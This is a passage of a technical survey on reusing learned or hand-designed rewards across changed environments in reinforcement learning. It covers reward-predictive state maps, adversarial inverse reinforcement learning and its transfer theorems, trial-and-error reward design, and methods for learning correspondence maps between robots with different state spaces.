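Lehnert and Littman instead propose reusing only the map that merges the states. In the 2019 paper, they call a map reward-predictive if the merged state and a planned sequence of actions are enough to predict the expected reward at each step. This must hold for every sequence of actions, so the map does not depend on any one policy.

By contrast, some maps keep only what the best policy needs. On the 3 × 3 grid, the best policy is always to go right, so a single merged state is enough. Hlynsson and Wiskott (2021), in *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping*, illustrate the drawback by moving the reward to the middle column. An agent with a single state then can't tell whether to go left or right, whereas an agent that knows its column only has to learn new rewards for three states.

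In the main grid experiment of the 2019 paper, the agent learned a map from 100 cells to a 50-dimensional code in one task, then reused it unchanged in a second task with different barriers and goals. With the reward-predictive map, the agent often found a near-optimal route of at most 22 steps using less data than an agent without a map needed. With a map trained to predict the first task's best values, the agent failed in almost every trial, reaching the limit of 5,000 steps. That kind of map tends to merge cells at similar distances from the old goal, even cells in opposite corners, which need different moves in the second task.

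*Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning* (Lehnert, Littman and Frank, 2020) compared this approach with successor features. The agents solved a series of five mazes built from two mirror-image layouts, with an irrelevant variable such as light or dark added to the state. The reward-predictive agent learned in the first two mazes which states differed only in the irrelevant variable, and it then learned faster in the remaining three. Agents that carried over their successor features did worse than agents that started from scratch in each maze.

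These conditions are favourable because the experimenters built the tasks to share a hidden set of clusters. Lehnert and Littman (2018) tested what happens when the clusters don't quite match. They generated processes with 50 states in five clusters, learned a map on one of them, and reused it on 20 others with new rewards and transitions. Prediction errors were small. When they moved one state to a different cluster in each new process, the errors rose significantly, though most stayed below 2 on a scale of 10.

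All of these experiments keep the map and change the reward, rather than keeping the reward and changing the description. They are still relevant because in both cases the map must not merge states that have different rewards. A combination lock from the 2019 paper shows how a map that works well for one reward can fail this condition for another. The lock has three dials with five positions each, and in training the right dial spins at random and has no effect on the reward. A reward-predictive map ignores that dial, which reduces 125 states to 25. This map worked almost as well as a hand-made one on a new lock where the right dial also spun at random. On another lock the reward depends on the left and right dials, so the same map merges winning combinations with losing ones, and an agent that sees only the merged states cannot tell them apart however long it trains.

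### States that follow from the goal

*States as goal-directed concepts* (Amir, Niv and Langdon, 2024) derives states from a goal, whereas the work discussed so far starts with states and assigns rewards to them. The approach resembles, in formal terms, the philosophical claim that a partition of possibilities already reflects values. It starts with experiences, which are sequences of observations and actions. A goal is a ranking of probability distributions over experiences, and a "telic" state is a set of distributions that the goal ranks as equal. In the paper's simplest example, an agent pulls one of two levers and cares only about its expected number of wins. Any two policies with the same expected wins therefore produce distributions in the same telic state.

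Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, give the example of a walk to the park. If the walker only wants to get there, every route belongs to the same telic state. If the walker also wants coffee on the way, that state splits into routes that pass the café and routes that don't. *Learning telic-controllable state representations* (2024) describes a learning algorithm in which the agent refines its goal in this way until small changes of policy are enough to reach every telic state.

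Under this definition, a merged state never mixes outcomes that differ in value under the goal, so the merging problem disappears while the goal stays the same. If the goal changes, the splitting problem returns. For example, a walker who remembered only "reached the park" has no record of which routes passed the café. The definition doesn't help with a new sensor either. The goal ranks experiences made up of the old observations, so a recording from a new camera can't be ranked until someone translates it into those observations.

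### Where the map comes from

The conditions for carrying a reward over all assume a known translation between the old and new states. Checking whether a merger is safe requires knowing which old states each new state covers, along with their rewards and transitions. In *Reward-Predictive Clustering*, Lehnert, Frank and Littman (2022) train neural networks to find the clusters from recorded trajectories, but those recordings include the rewards. It is harder to learn a map between two descriptions when only one of them comes with rewards, and researchers have mostly studied this problem in simulators.

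A wrong map can also satisfy the theory's condition on transitions. Without the trapdoor, the floor of the coin grid is symmetric from left to right, so a map that flips the grid and swaps the two actions to match gets every transition right. If the coin is always in the bottom right corner and the reward refers only to the agent's position, this map moves the reward to the bottom left. The condition on rewards would rule the map out, but the engineer can't check that condition without the correct rewards in the new description, which the map was meant to provide.

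## Simulator experiments: reusing a learned reward after the environment or body changes

If only the dynamics change, the states stay the same and no map between old and new states is needed. A learned reward can still fail, because it may include potential shaping that demonstrations cannot rule out, and a shaped reward may favour the wrong actions under new dynamics. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduces a method for separating the reward from the shaping. It tests the method in simulators by changing the environment or the agent's body and then training a new policy on the reward learned before the change.

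### Separating the reward from the shaping

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) alternates between training a policy and training a discriminator. The discriminator is a classifier that estimates the probability that a step came from the expert's demonstrations rather than from the policy. Training the policy to raise this probability makes its behaviour more like the expert's.

An earlier method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), works in the same way but does not yield a usable reward. Once the policy matches the expert, the best possible discriminator outputs 0.5 for every step, so it no longer favours any action. Fu and colleagues give the discriminator a special form that avoids this:

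D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / (exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a | s)).

Here π is the current policy and f is a learned function. At the end of training D is still 0.5 everywhere, but this now requires exp f to equal π(a | s), so f is the logarithm of the expert's action probability. If the expert goes right 80% of the time in some state, f is log 0.8 ≈ −0.22 for that action. For an action the expert takes 1% of the time, f is about −4.6.

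This f is a valid reward in the training environment, but it contains little more than the expert's policy. On the coin grid it would reward going right along the bottom row, even after the trapdoor opened. Fu and colleagues call such a reward "entangled" with the dynamics. To disentangle it, they split f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The terms with h have the form of potential shaping, so they can absorb whatever part of the learned reward depends on the old dynamics. After training, the engineer discards h and keeps g. Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the value function plus a constant. The proof assumes that the environment is deterministic, that the true reward depends only on the state, that training reaches its optimum, and that the dynamics satisfy a condition called decomposability.

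### Two theorems on state-only rewards

A learned reward is disentangled, in Fu and colleagues' definition, if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in a given set. They prove two theorems for the case where the true reward depends only on the state:

1. If the learned reward also depends only on the state, produces the optimal policy in the training environment, and was learned under decomposable dynamics, it is disentangled with respect to all dynamics.
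2. If a learned reward is disentangled with respect to all dynamics, it must depend only on the state.

The proof of the second theorem uses three states and two actions whose effects are swapped, much like the earlier table of true and shaped rewards.

The dynamics are decomposable if every pair of states is linked. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from some common state. If A is linked to B and B to C, then A is also linked to C.

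A chessboard shows what can go wrong without this. Suppose a piece has to move one square up, down, left or right each turn. Every move takes it to a square of the other colour, so no white square is linked to a black one. With γ = 0.9, a learner could add 0.9 to the reward for every white square and subtract 1 for every black one. These changes cancel along any path, since 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0, and the expert's behaviour doesn't reveal them. If the piece is later allowed to stay where it is, it can collect the extra 0.9 every turn by waiting on a white square.

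The proof of the first theorem starts from the difference φ(s) between the learned and true rewards. If both rewards produce the same policy, there must be some function u with

φ(s) = γ · E[u(s′) | s, a] − u(s) for every action a.

The left side does not depend on the action, so the expected value of u in the next state must be the same whatever the agent does. If each action has only one possible outcome, all the states reachable from s in one step have the same u. The links extend this to the whole environment, so u is constant and so is φ.

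With random outcomes, however, only the averages have to match, so the argument no longer works. If the agent jumps to a random state whatever it does, every pair of states is linked and the dynamics are decomposable, but a learner can't infer anything about the reward from the expert's behaviour. It could return any state-only reward, including one that fails once actions affect the next state. The first theorem therefore needs a stronger condition than the paper gives: only a constant u can have the same expected value at the next state under every action.

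### The transfer tests

In each test, Fu and colleagues trained an expert on the true reward, then hid that reward from the learner. The smallest test used randomly generated problems with 16 states and four actions, where the true reward was 1 for acting in one state and 0 elsewhere. AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward up to a constant. When the reward could also depend on the action, AIRL learned a shaped version of the true reward. After a change in the dynamics, the state-only reward still led to near-optimal behaviour, but the shaped one did not.

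In the maze test, a point moves through a small two-dimensional maze towards a goal. During training, it has to go round the left side of a wall. The wall then moves and blocks that path, so the point has to go round the right side.

In the third test, a simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, learns to run forwards. The experimenters then shrink and disable its two front legs. It can still move forwards, but only with a very different gait.

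The table gives mean scores over five runs in the changed environments, where higher is better. Guided cost learning is an older adversarial method whose discriminator classifies whole trajectories instead of single steps.

| What was transferred | Maze with moved wall | Ant with disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| Guided cost learning, state-action reward | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| Guided cost learning, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
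| AIRL, state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| Policy copied from GAIL | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

The most informative comparison is between the two versions of AIRL, which differ only in whether the reward can depend on the action. In the maze, the state-only reward did almost as well as the true reward, while the state-action reward did about as badly as the copied policy because it rewarded the agent for taking the old path. Guided cost learning is a weaker comparison, since it also did poorly on most tasks without transfer.

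When an ant with a damaged body was retrained on the state-only reward, it learned a gait that was not in the demonstrations. The original ant ran sideways, while the retrained one turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs. But it scored less than half as much as an ant with the same damage trained on the true reward, so the learned reward did not fully capture the true one.

Restricting the reward to states can also lower performance when the environment and body stay the same. In ordinary imitation of a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with a state-action reward and 891.9 with a state-only one. A state-only reward cannot, for example, penalize the effort of an action, as rewards for robots commonly do.

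Later work gives some support to the maze and ant results. In *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019) trained a model on demonstrations of many related tasks to infer the reward for a new task from a single demonstration. Re-optimising that reward scored −9.04 in a maze with a shifted wall and 152.6 on a disabled ant. Copying the policy scored −28.93 in the maze, close to Fu and colleagues' figure.

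*oIRL* (Venuto, Precup and colleagues, 2020) tested AIRL on ants with altered bodies. AIRL scored −11.6 on an ant with legs twice the normal length, against 142.9 for training on the true reward, and 134.3 on an ant with one shortened leg, against 335.4. *oIRL* transferred the trained policy without re-optimising it, so the low scores measure how well the policy transferred and do not show that the learned reward was wrong.

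More recent methods have narrowed the gap with expert performance on simulated ants with disabled legs. On Wizwand's leaderboard *Inverse Reinforcement Learning on Ant Leg 1,3 disabled (Target)*, which has results from January 2025, the best method, TraIRL, scores 2,918, compared with 3,369 for an expert and 2,098 for a variant of AIRL. These scores are on a different scale from Fu and colleagues', so scores can be compared only within each set.

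### Rewards that depend on the training run

A reward from adversarial training can be hard to reuse for reasons other than shaping. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (Luo, Cao and Yu, 2022) points out that the discriminator keeps learning while the policy improves. Late in training, its data is mostly good behaviour, and it loses the ability to recognise bad behaviour. A new policy starts out bad, so its first rewards are unreliable.

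Luo and colleagues confirmed this on the half-cheetah with GAIL. They saved a copy of the discriminator every five iterations and used each copy to score behaviour of varying quality. The early copies were better at recognising poor behaviour. The final one gave poor behaviour higher rewards than good behaviour, so training a new policy on it would initially push the policy away from good behaviour, even in the original environment.

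Fu and colleagues had noticed the same problem and partly dealt with it by training each discriminator on samples from the previous 20 iterations as well. Luo and colleagues instead average the rewards from all the saved discriminators, about 100 in a run of 500 iterations.

Luo and colleagues also drop the restriction to state-only rewards. Their method converts the state and the action into two separate codes, and the discriminator receives only these codes. Another network predicts the next state from the codes, and training adjusts them to make this prediction as hard as possible. Without information about what follows an action, the discriminator should be unable to build the old dynamics into the reward. Too much of this pressure also removes information that the reward needs, so its weight has to be set carefully. They used a weight of 0.0003 for two of their robots and 1.0 for the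 ant.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots under varying gravity. They trained a new policy on the learned reward and checked after each update whether its scores under the learned and true rewards had moved in the same direction. With their method, the scores did so 91% to 94% of the time, depending on the robot, and the resulting policies did about as well as policies trained on the true reward. With state-only AIRL, the scores moved in the same direction only 29% to 61% of the time. The comparison may be unfair to AIRL, because they took its reward from the final discriminator alone, while their own method used the discriminator's whole history.

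When they changed joint damping as well as gravity, the ant did much worse with the learned reward than with a copied policy. They suggest that the ant's many state and action variables made it hard to remove the information about dynamics.

### How often the theorem's condition holds

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that poor transfer is not AIRL's fault. They replace decomposability with a condition on the matrix P, which gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state under the expert's policy. If there are |S| states and I is the identity matrix, the condition is

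rank(P − I) = |S| − 1.

They claim this is necessary and sufficient for a state-only reward to transfer when γ is close to 1. Since P is usually unknown, they treat it as random. They prove that, in a large environment, P − I has one singular value of exactly zero and the others are all close to 1, so the condition holds with high probability. In simulations with 900 and 2,500 states, the singular values matched this prediction. The result also covers environments with a few known obstacles, though wider barriers moved the singular values further from 1.

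However, the condition is not sufficient. The environment where the agent jumps to a random state whatever it does is again a counterexample. Its matrix satisfies the rank condition, but the expert's behaviour gives no information about the reward. The proof fails because it averages over the expert's actions, whereas identifying a reward requires comparing the effects of different actions.

The conclusion is probably still right for truly random dynamics. If two actions have independently random effects, the stronger condition from the previous theorem holds with probability 1. Real environments are not random in this way, and many contain variables that no action affects, such as the weather in Rolland and colleagues' example. The stronger condition fails in those environments.

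Zhang and colleagues' experiments do not depend on the theorem. They trained the policy with two reinforcement learning algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns only from the current policy's behaviour, and soft actor-critic (SAC), which also reuses older data. They varied the algorithm both while learning the reward and while reusing it. They ran three maze tests and two ant tests, in which the ant's legs were either disabled or lengthened.

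Learning the reward with PPO and re-optimising it with SAC worked best overall, performing nearly as well as training on the true reward in all five tests. Using PPO for both steps did well in the simplest maze but worse elsewhere, and rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly. So whether a PPO-learned reward appeared to transfer could depend on which algorithm re-optimised it.

### Rewards tuned to one learning algorithm

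Hand-designed rewards have a similar problem. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied an agent on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step. Its true score is the number of steps out of 200 on which it isn't hungry. The reward function has four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

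Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such reward functions with Q-learning, a standard algorithm, and ranked the functions by the agents' true scores over the whole of training. They then changed one setting and ranked the functions again. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings had the same order, and 0 would mean they were unrelated. The correlation was 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 between two learning rates, which set how much the agent adjusts after each step. They also compared 107 reward functions across four algorithms and found correlations from −0.08 to 0.25.

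One reward was 0.1 in the best state and −1 in every other state. Its average score was about 5,000 to 20,000 with a discount factor of 0.99, and about 87,000 to 102,000 with a discount factor of 0.8.

These correlations mix two effects. The discount factor can change which policy is best under a reward, while the learning rate can only change how quickly, or whether, the agent finds that policy. Because the rankings count performance throughout training, a reward can also rank low just because agents learn from it slowly. The study covers only one small grid world, and many of the 5,196 rewards described the task poorly.

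Booth and colleagues also asked 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for this task. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 had rejected another reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a classifier fitted too closely to its training data.

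Some of the submitted rewards also failed when the layout changed. While 83% of participants chose a reward that was correct with food and water in adjacent corners, only 47% chose one that was still correct with them in opposite corners. One participant gave a reward of 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty and 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty. With the food far away, the best policy under this reward is to stay hungry beside the water and collect 0.5 per step.

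Most participants had set the reward values by asking how good each state was, without considering how rewards add up over time. A reward chosen this way can depend on distances the designer never thought about, even though it refers only to hunger and thirst.

In transfer experiments, a low score after re-optimisation can therefore come from a wrong reward or from an algorithm that learns badly from a correct one. Fu and colleagues also trained the same algorithm on the true reward, which helps to separate the two, and it reached 315.5 on the disabled ant. The learned reward led to a lower score, but this comparison does not show whether it encoded the wrong goal or a correct goal that was harder to learn from.

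### The state variables keep their meaning

Re-optimising a policy against a learned reward is a demanding test of the reward, because it drives the policy towards states where the reward is too high, including ones the expert never visited. Comparing the reward with more demonstrations from the old environment would miss many of these errors.

But in all of these experiments, the inputs to the reward mean the same thing before and after the change. In the maze, the wall moves, but the coordinate system and the goal's position stay the same. A reward for reaching the goal and a reward for reaching the goal's coordinates would therefore both pass the test, just as a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the corner would both pass if the coin never moved.

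The ant test is similar. Disabling the ant's legs changes how its actions affect its movement, but each state variable still describes the same part of the body or the same motion. Fu and colleagues' learned reward was a weighted sum of these variables. If the weight on forward velocity were positive and an engineer reversed the sign of that reading, retraining the ant on the same reward would teach it to run backwards.

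## Simulator experiments: learned maps between different state spaces

A reward function written for a three-joint robot arm cannot take a four-joint arm's state as input, because the four-joint arm has more state variables. As with the new camera on the coin grid, the engineer needs a correspondence map φ from new states to old ones, so that the old reward can be reused as R(φ(x)). Reusing an old policy also requires a second map, from the old arm's actions to the new arm's, because the policy outputs actions for the old arm.

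Roboticists have developed several ways to learn such maps from data, mostly to save training time. The methods differ in the information they use to connect the two environments. This difference matters because transitions alone do not always determine the map, as the flipped coin grid showed.

### Two maps through a symmetric maze

Suppose a T-shaped maze has a start, a junction and two arms of equal length. The old reward is 1 in the left arm and 0 elsewhere. A new robot with different sensors and motors enters an identical maze. Its sensors give only a number from 1 to 4, and its motors accept the commands a, b and c. By trying commands at random, the engineer finds that c leads from 1 to 2, a leads from 2 to 3, and b leads from 2 to 4. Two maps fit these results:

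| New description | First map | Second map |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | Start | Start |
| State 2 | Junction | Junction |
| State 3 | Left arm | Right arm |
| State 4 | Right arm | Left arm |
| Command a | Go left | Go right |
| Command b | Go right | Go left |
| Command c | Go forward | Go forward |

Both maps preserve every transition, but the first puts the reward in state 3 and the second puts it in state 4. If the first map is correct, a robot trained with the second goes to the wrong arm every time and still gets a perfect score on the converted reward. More exploration can't show which map is correct, because the new transitions also fit both.

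One labelled pair, such as "state 3 is the left arm", rules out the second map. The label "state 2 is the junction" would not help, because it is true under both maps. Knowing what the actions do is also enough. If the robot had kept its old motors, the engineer would know that action a means "go left", so state 3 would have to be the left arm.

Mazes with more symmetry need more labels. If four identical arms meet at a junction, 24 maps preserve the transitions. Labelling one arm leaves six of these maps, labelling two arms leaves two maps, and labelling three arms leaves only the correct map.

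### Pairing states by time

In *Learning Invariant Feature Spaces to Transfer Skills with Reinforcement Learning*, Gupta, Devin and colleagues (2017) get labelled pairs from a skill that both robots already have, such as reaching for a target. Both robots perform the skill, and the method pairs the states they are in at the same time step. This assumes they perform it at about the same pace. A second version relaxes this assumption by repeatedly re-pairing the states with dynamic time warping, which stretches one sequence to fit another.

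The method does not convert one robot's states directly into the other's. Two networks, f and g, convert each robot's state into a shared code. For an old state s paired with a new state x, the loss is

‖f(s) − g(x)‖ + ‖s − D₁(f(s))‖ + ‖x − D₂(g(x))‖.

Minimizing the first term brings the two codes closer together. On its own, this term would be lowest if both networks always output zero, so the other two terms penalize errors in the decoder networks D₁ and D₂ as they reconstruct each state from its code.

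The old robot then performs a task that the new one has not learned. At each step k, the new robot gets an extra reward of −α‖f(s_k) − g(x_k)‖, where s_k is the old robot's state at that step and α is a weight. (The published formula omits the minus sign, without which the new robot would earn more by straying from the old robot's path.)

In the main test, a simulated three-link arm helped train a four-link arm to reach through a narrow opening and press a button. The task's own reward depended only on how far the button had moved. With the extra reward, the four-link arm succeeded almost every time after seven rounds of training, whereas without it the arm never succeeded in 75 rounds. A linear method for finding the shared code needed about four times as much experience to reach a 60% success rate. The code also worked better when Gupta and colleagues trained it on three shared skills than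 on any one of them.

In another test, the old arm had a motor at each joint, while tendons moved the new one. The new arm's state consisted of tendon lengths and speeds, with no joint angles. The new arm learned to pull a block when given the extra reward, but succeeded in at most 4.2% of attempts without it.

### Matching whole tasks

Pairing states is difficult when robots start from different positions or work at very different speeds. *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2019) requires only that both robots demonstrate the same set of tasks. Its method learns a map f from the new robot's states to the old robot's, and a map g from the old robot's actions to the new robot's. The new robot's policy, π̂, converts the current state with f, finds the old policy's action for the converted state, and converts that action with g.

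Training minimises

−J(π̂) + λ · d(σ̂, σ).

J(π̂) is the performance of this combined policy. The method estimates it from how closely the policy imitates the new robot's demonstrations. σ is the distribution of transitions when the old robot follows its own policy, σ̂ is the distribution of the new robot's transitions after conversion, and d is a distance between the two. The method measures d with a discriminator for each task, which learns to distinguish converted transitions from real ones.

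Kim and colleagues call a valid map a reduction. It resembles the homomorphisms described earlier, except that it preserves which actions are optimal rather than rewards. For finite environments with deterministic dynamics and some further conditions, they prove that a map that perfectly meets both training objectives is a reduction. They also prove that a reduction turns an optimal old policy into an optimal new one.

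Under these theorems, more than one reduction may exist. Each demonstrated task has its own set of valid maps, and the method looks for a map that is valid for all the tasks. More tasks usually leave fewer candidates, which makes the chosen map more likely to work on a new task. In the T-shaped maze, both maps fit demonstrations of "go to the junction", but only the correct one fits demonstrations of "go to the left arm". The task names therefore serve as labels, although nobody pairs individual states.

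The method found nearly correct maps in three cases where the correct map was known. Its average error was 0.057 between two pendulums, 0.178 between a pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart, and 0.092 between two views of the same arm. The best alternative methods had errors of 0.72, 1.62 and 5.12, respectively.

However, the error for the pole counted only its angle and angular velocity. Kim and colleagues left out the cart's position and velocity because these are redundant once the robot has learned the optimal policy. But a reward for keeping the cart near the middle of its track would depend on them, so a map with low error by this measure could still fail to preserve that reward.

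The transfer tests used a two-link arm as the new robot. The old robot was a noisy version of the same arm, an arm with three links, or the same arm seen from another viewpoint. After learning the maps from simple reaching tasks, the new robot had to reach distant goals, push a block or trace letters without further trial-and-error training. The old robot's demonstrations, converted through the maps, were about as useful as the new robot's own.

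In the letter-tracing test, the viewpoints differed by 180 degrees, so a joint at (1, 1) in one description was at (−1, −1) in the other. The learned map covered only the variables describing the arm, not the goal's coordinates, so the test did not show whether a learned map could translate the goal. *Cross-domain Imitation from Observations* (2021) later learned state maps from demonstrations that did not record actions.

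### Cycles through the dynamics

*Learning Cross-Domain Correspondence for Control with Dynamics Cycle-Consistency* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) does not use shared tasks. In most of the tests, both robots took random actions.

The method builds on cycle-consistency, an idea from image translation, which requires that a state mapped into the other state space and back come out unchanged. This requirement is weak because the reverse map can undo the first map's mistakes. For example, the first map could swap two neighbouring moments, sending x_t to y_{t+1} and x_{t+1} to y_t, and the reverse map could swap them back.

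Dynamics cycle-consistency adds a comparison between two routes to the same result. One route lets the new robot act and then converts its next state. The other converts the state and action first, then predicts what the old robot would do. The loss is the difference:

‖G(x_{t+1}) − T(G(x_t), H(x_t, a_t))‖.

G converts states, H converts actions, and T predicts the old robot's next state. Swapping neighbouring moments now increases the loss, because the converted states come in the wrong order. Zhang and colleagues train T first and freeze it, because otherwise all the networks could reduce the loss to zero by outputting only zeros. They also use discriminators to keep the converted states realistic.

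The table shows how well policies trained in the old description worked in the new one. The scores are rewards, except for the reaching arm, where they are success rates.

| Change | Policy in its original setting | Transfer with ordinary cycle-consistency | Transfer with dynamics cycle-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, internal state to images | 6,270 | −119 | 1,504 |
| Finger spinning an object, internal state to images | 804 | 0 | 341 |
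| Reaching arm, internal state to images | 100% | 0% | 92% |
| Half-cheetah, two legs to three | 6,270 | −43 | 2,471 |
| Swimmer, three limbs to four | 366 | 14 | 204 |

The method also worked on a physical robot arm. It learned to estimate the position of the arm's hand from 11,000 transitions on video. Its error on new random movements was 0.025, compared with 0.18 for ordinary cycle-consistency.

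Yet both maps of the T-shaped maze have a dynamics loss of zero. The experiments avoided this problem partly by using other information. In the image tests, both descriptions were of the same robot, so Zhang and colleagues kept the actions fixed, which is like knowing that command a means "go left". In the tests with extra legs or limbs, training started from a hand-designed guess at the action map, in which shared joints kept their actions and each new joint copied its nearest neighbour. That guess alone transferred poorly, but it started the search near a sensible map.

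*Weakly Supervised Correspondence Learning* (2022) notes that two maps can make mistakes that cancel out, and supplements the dynamics loss with annotators' rough judgements about which states are similar.

### Matching distances

A cheetah's state and a two-legged walker's state have different variables, so the distance between them has no clear meaning. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance instead compares distances within one space with distances within the other. It comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the best way to match one distribution to another. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes this distance as a way to handle robots with different sensors, viewpoints or bodies.

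Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, use it to train a robot from a single demonstration by a different robot. The squared distance is the minimum, over all matchings u, of

Σ |d₁(s, s′) − d₂(x, x′)|² · u(s, x) · u(s′, x′),

summed over all pairs of old states s, s′ and new states x, x′. Here u(s, x) is the weight with which s is matched to x, and d₁ and d₂ are the distances within each space. (In the full method, each s or x also includes an action.)

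A small example uses only the junction and the ends of the two arms in the maze, with equal weights. If the left arm is 2 metres long and the right arm 3, the sum is 0 for the correct matching. The mirror matching pairs a distance of 2 with one of 3 in four terms, so its sum is 4 × 1 × 1/9 ≈ 0.44. With arms of equal length, both matchings give 0. With arms of 2 and 2.1 metres, the mirror matching gives only about 0.004, and noisy data could easily hide the difference.

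Training repeats three steps:

1. The new robot acts for one episode.
2. The method finds the best matching between this episode and the demonstration.
3. Each state and action gets a reward equal to minus its share of the mismatch, and the policy is updated to increase the total.

Fickinger and colleagues prove that the learned policy is optimal "up to an isometry" if the two environments have maps between them that preserve all distances and match the rewards, transitions and starting states. This means that some distance-preserving map turns the learned policy into an optimal one. The learned policy itself may still be bad, which they describe as a limitation.

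The method worked in a mirror image of the original maze, where every policy with the right distances was optimal. It also transferred the task of swinging a pole upright from a pendulum with three state variables to a pole on a cart with five.

In the hardest test, a walker learned from one demonstration of a running cheetah. It ran either forwards or backwards depending on the random seed, because running backwards produces the same pattern of distances and the measure does not account for the order in which states occur. Fickinger and colleagues suggest trying several seeds to find an optimal policy. But someone must then judge which walker is going the right way, which is a form of labelling.

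### When unlabelled data are enough

The same ambiguity arises outside robotics. *Risk Bounds for Unsupervised Cross-Domain Mapping with IPMs* (2018) calls it "the alignment problem". If two items are equally common in one dataset, so are their counterparts in the other, and frequencies alone cannot show which item matches which counterpart.

Whether more than one map fits depends on what the map has to preserve. If it only has to preserve frequencies, more than one nearly always fits. *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (2026) cites earlier results that, under mild conditions, the points of any continuous distribution can be rearranged without changing the distribution. As its title says, the paper resolves the ambiguity with one aligned pair. Many rearrangements leave a given point in place, so one pair is not enough by itself, and the result must also restrict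 which maps are allowed.

If the map must also preserve distances, it is usually unique. *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* (2026) proves that it is unique if and only if the data have no symmetry, meaning no rearrangement that preserves both distances and frequencies. Most distributions have no symmetry, and a small change to such a distribution cannot create one.

This favourable result assumes that both descriptions come from the same underlying data. Suppose both robots in the T-shaped maze spend 60% of their time in the left arm and 40% in the right. Matching the frequencies then pairs the arms correctly. But if the old data came from a robot trained to go left, and the new data from one with a faulty wheel that pulls it to the right, matching frequencies would select the wrong map.

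When an exact symmetry exists, collecting more data of the same kind does not remove it. *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry* (2026) gives the example of two systems judging the similarity of nine colours spaced evenly around a colour wheel. Shifting every match between the two systems' colours by one place leaves all the similarities unchanged, so nine rotations fit equally well. Adding more evenly spaced colours would not show which rotation is correct.

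Some recent methods therefore combine unlabelled data with a few labels. One variant, mentioned in the survey of optimal transport, uses known pairs as anchors. *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning* (Chu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes unsupervised methods as often unstable and reports that learning was more stable with a small amount of supervision.

### Learning the map from new rewards

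Rewards in the new environment can also guide the map. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Domain Policy Optimization via Bellman Consistency and Hybrid Critics*, use this approach in a method called QAvatar, which has some of the strongest recent results for robots with different states and actions. It reuses the old robot's value function Q, which estimates the total discounted reward that follows an action. The method learns a state map φ and an action map ψ by minimising

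|r + γQ(φ(x′), ψ(a′)) − Q(φ(x), ψ(a))|².

Here r is the reward that the new robot receives for taking action a in state x, x′ is the next state and a′ is the next action. The loss is small when the old values, evaluated through the maps, are consistent with the new rewards.

The new robot also learns its own value function, and QAvatar gives more weight to whichever of the two, old or new, fits the new rewards better. Chen and colleagues prove a bound on the new policy's losses that accounts for the errors in both value functions, so the new policy can still do well when the old value function fits poorly.

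The table compares the number of training steps needed to reach a set score with QAvatar and with soft actor-critic, the same basic algorithm without transfer.

| Old robot to new robot | State variables | Action variables | Steps with QAvatar | Steps without transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, two legs to three | 17 to 23 | 6 to 9 | 126,000 | 176,000 |
| Ant, four legs to five | 111 to 133 | 8 to 10 | 206,000 | 346,000 |
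| Panda arm to UR5e arm, opening a door | 46 to 51 | 8 to 7 | 48,000 | 98,000 |
| Panda arm to UR5e arm, wiping a table | 37 to 34 | 7 to 6 | 72,000 | 98,000 |
| Car to legged robot, reaching a goal | 40 to 72 | 2 to 12 | 218,000 | 490,000 |

A later version of dynamics cycle-consistency, which ignores the new rewards, did much worse, scoring −253 on the three-legged half-cheetah against 11,586 for QAvatar. That score is hard to reconcile with the 2,471 that Zhang and colleagues reported for a similar transfer. Chen and colleagues wrote their own version of the later method because no public code existed, which may explain part of the difference.

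Rewards can distinguish between matches that cycle-consistency scores equally. For example, suppose two old four-move routes cross a 3 × 3 grid, and only one passes a treasure. Matching the new robot's best route to either old route gives a cycle-consistency loss of 0. The reward-based loss is 0 for the route with the treasure and 1 for the other.

A test with the ant is closer to the mirror maze. The old ant had learned to run forwards, and the new one, with an identical body, was rewarded for running backwards. When each state and action was mapped to itself, the old values were misleading, and QAvatar gave them little weight. When QAvatar could learn the maps, it used the ant's symmetry to treat the front as the back, and the old values became useful.

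The first map is correct by the usual standard because it matches each leg to itself, but the second is better for the new task. An agent that had only the old reward, "run forwards", would have no reason to choose the second map, which would send the ant the wrong way. So QAvatar can choose between the maps only because someone has already specified the goal in the new environment.

### What passes through the map

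These methods carry over different things, and most of them do not carry over a reward function.

| Work | What connects the two environments | What the new robot receives |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | States paired by time | An extra reward for following the old robot's path |
| Kim and colleagues | Demonstrations of the same tasks | A policy |
| Zhang and colleagues | Transitions, with known or roughly guessed actions | A policy |
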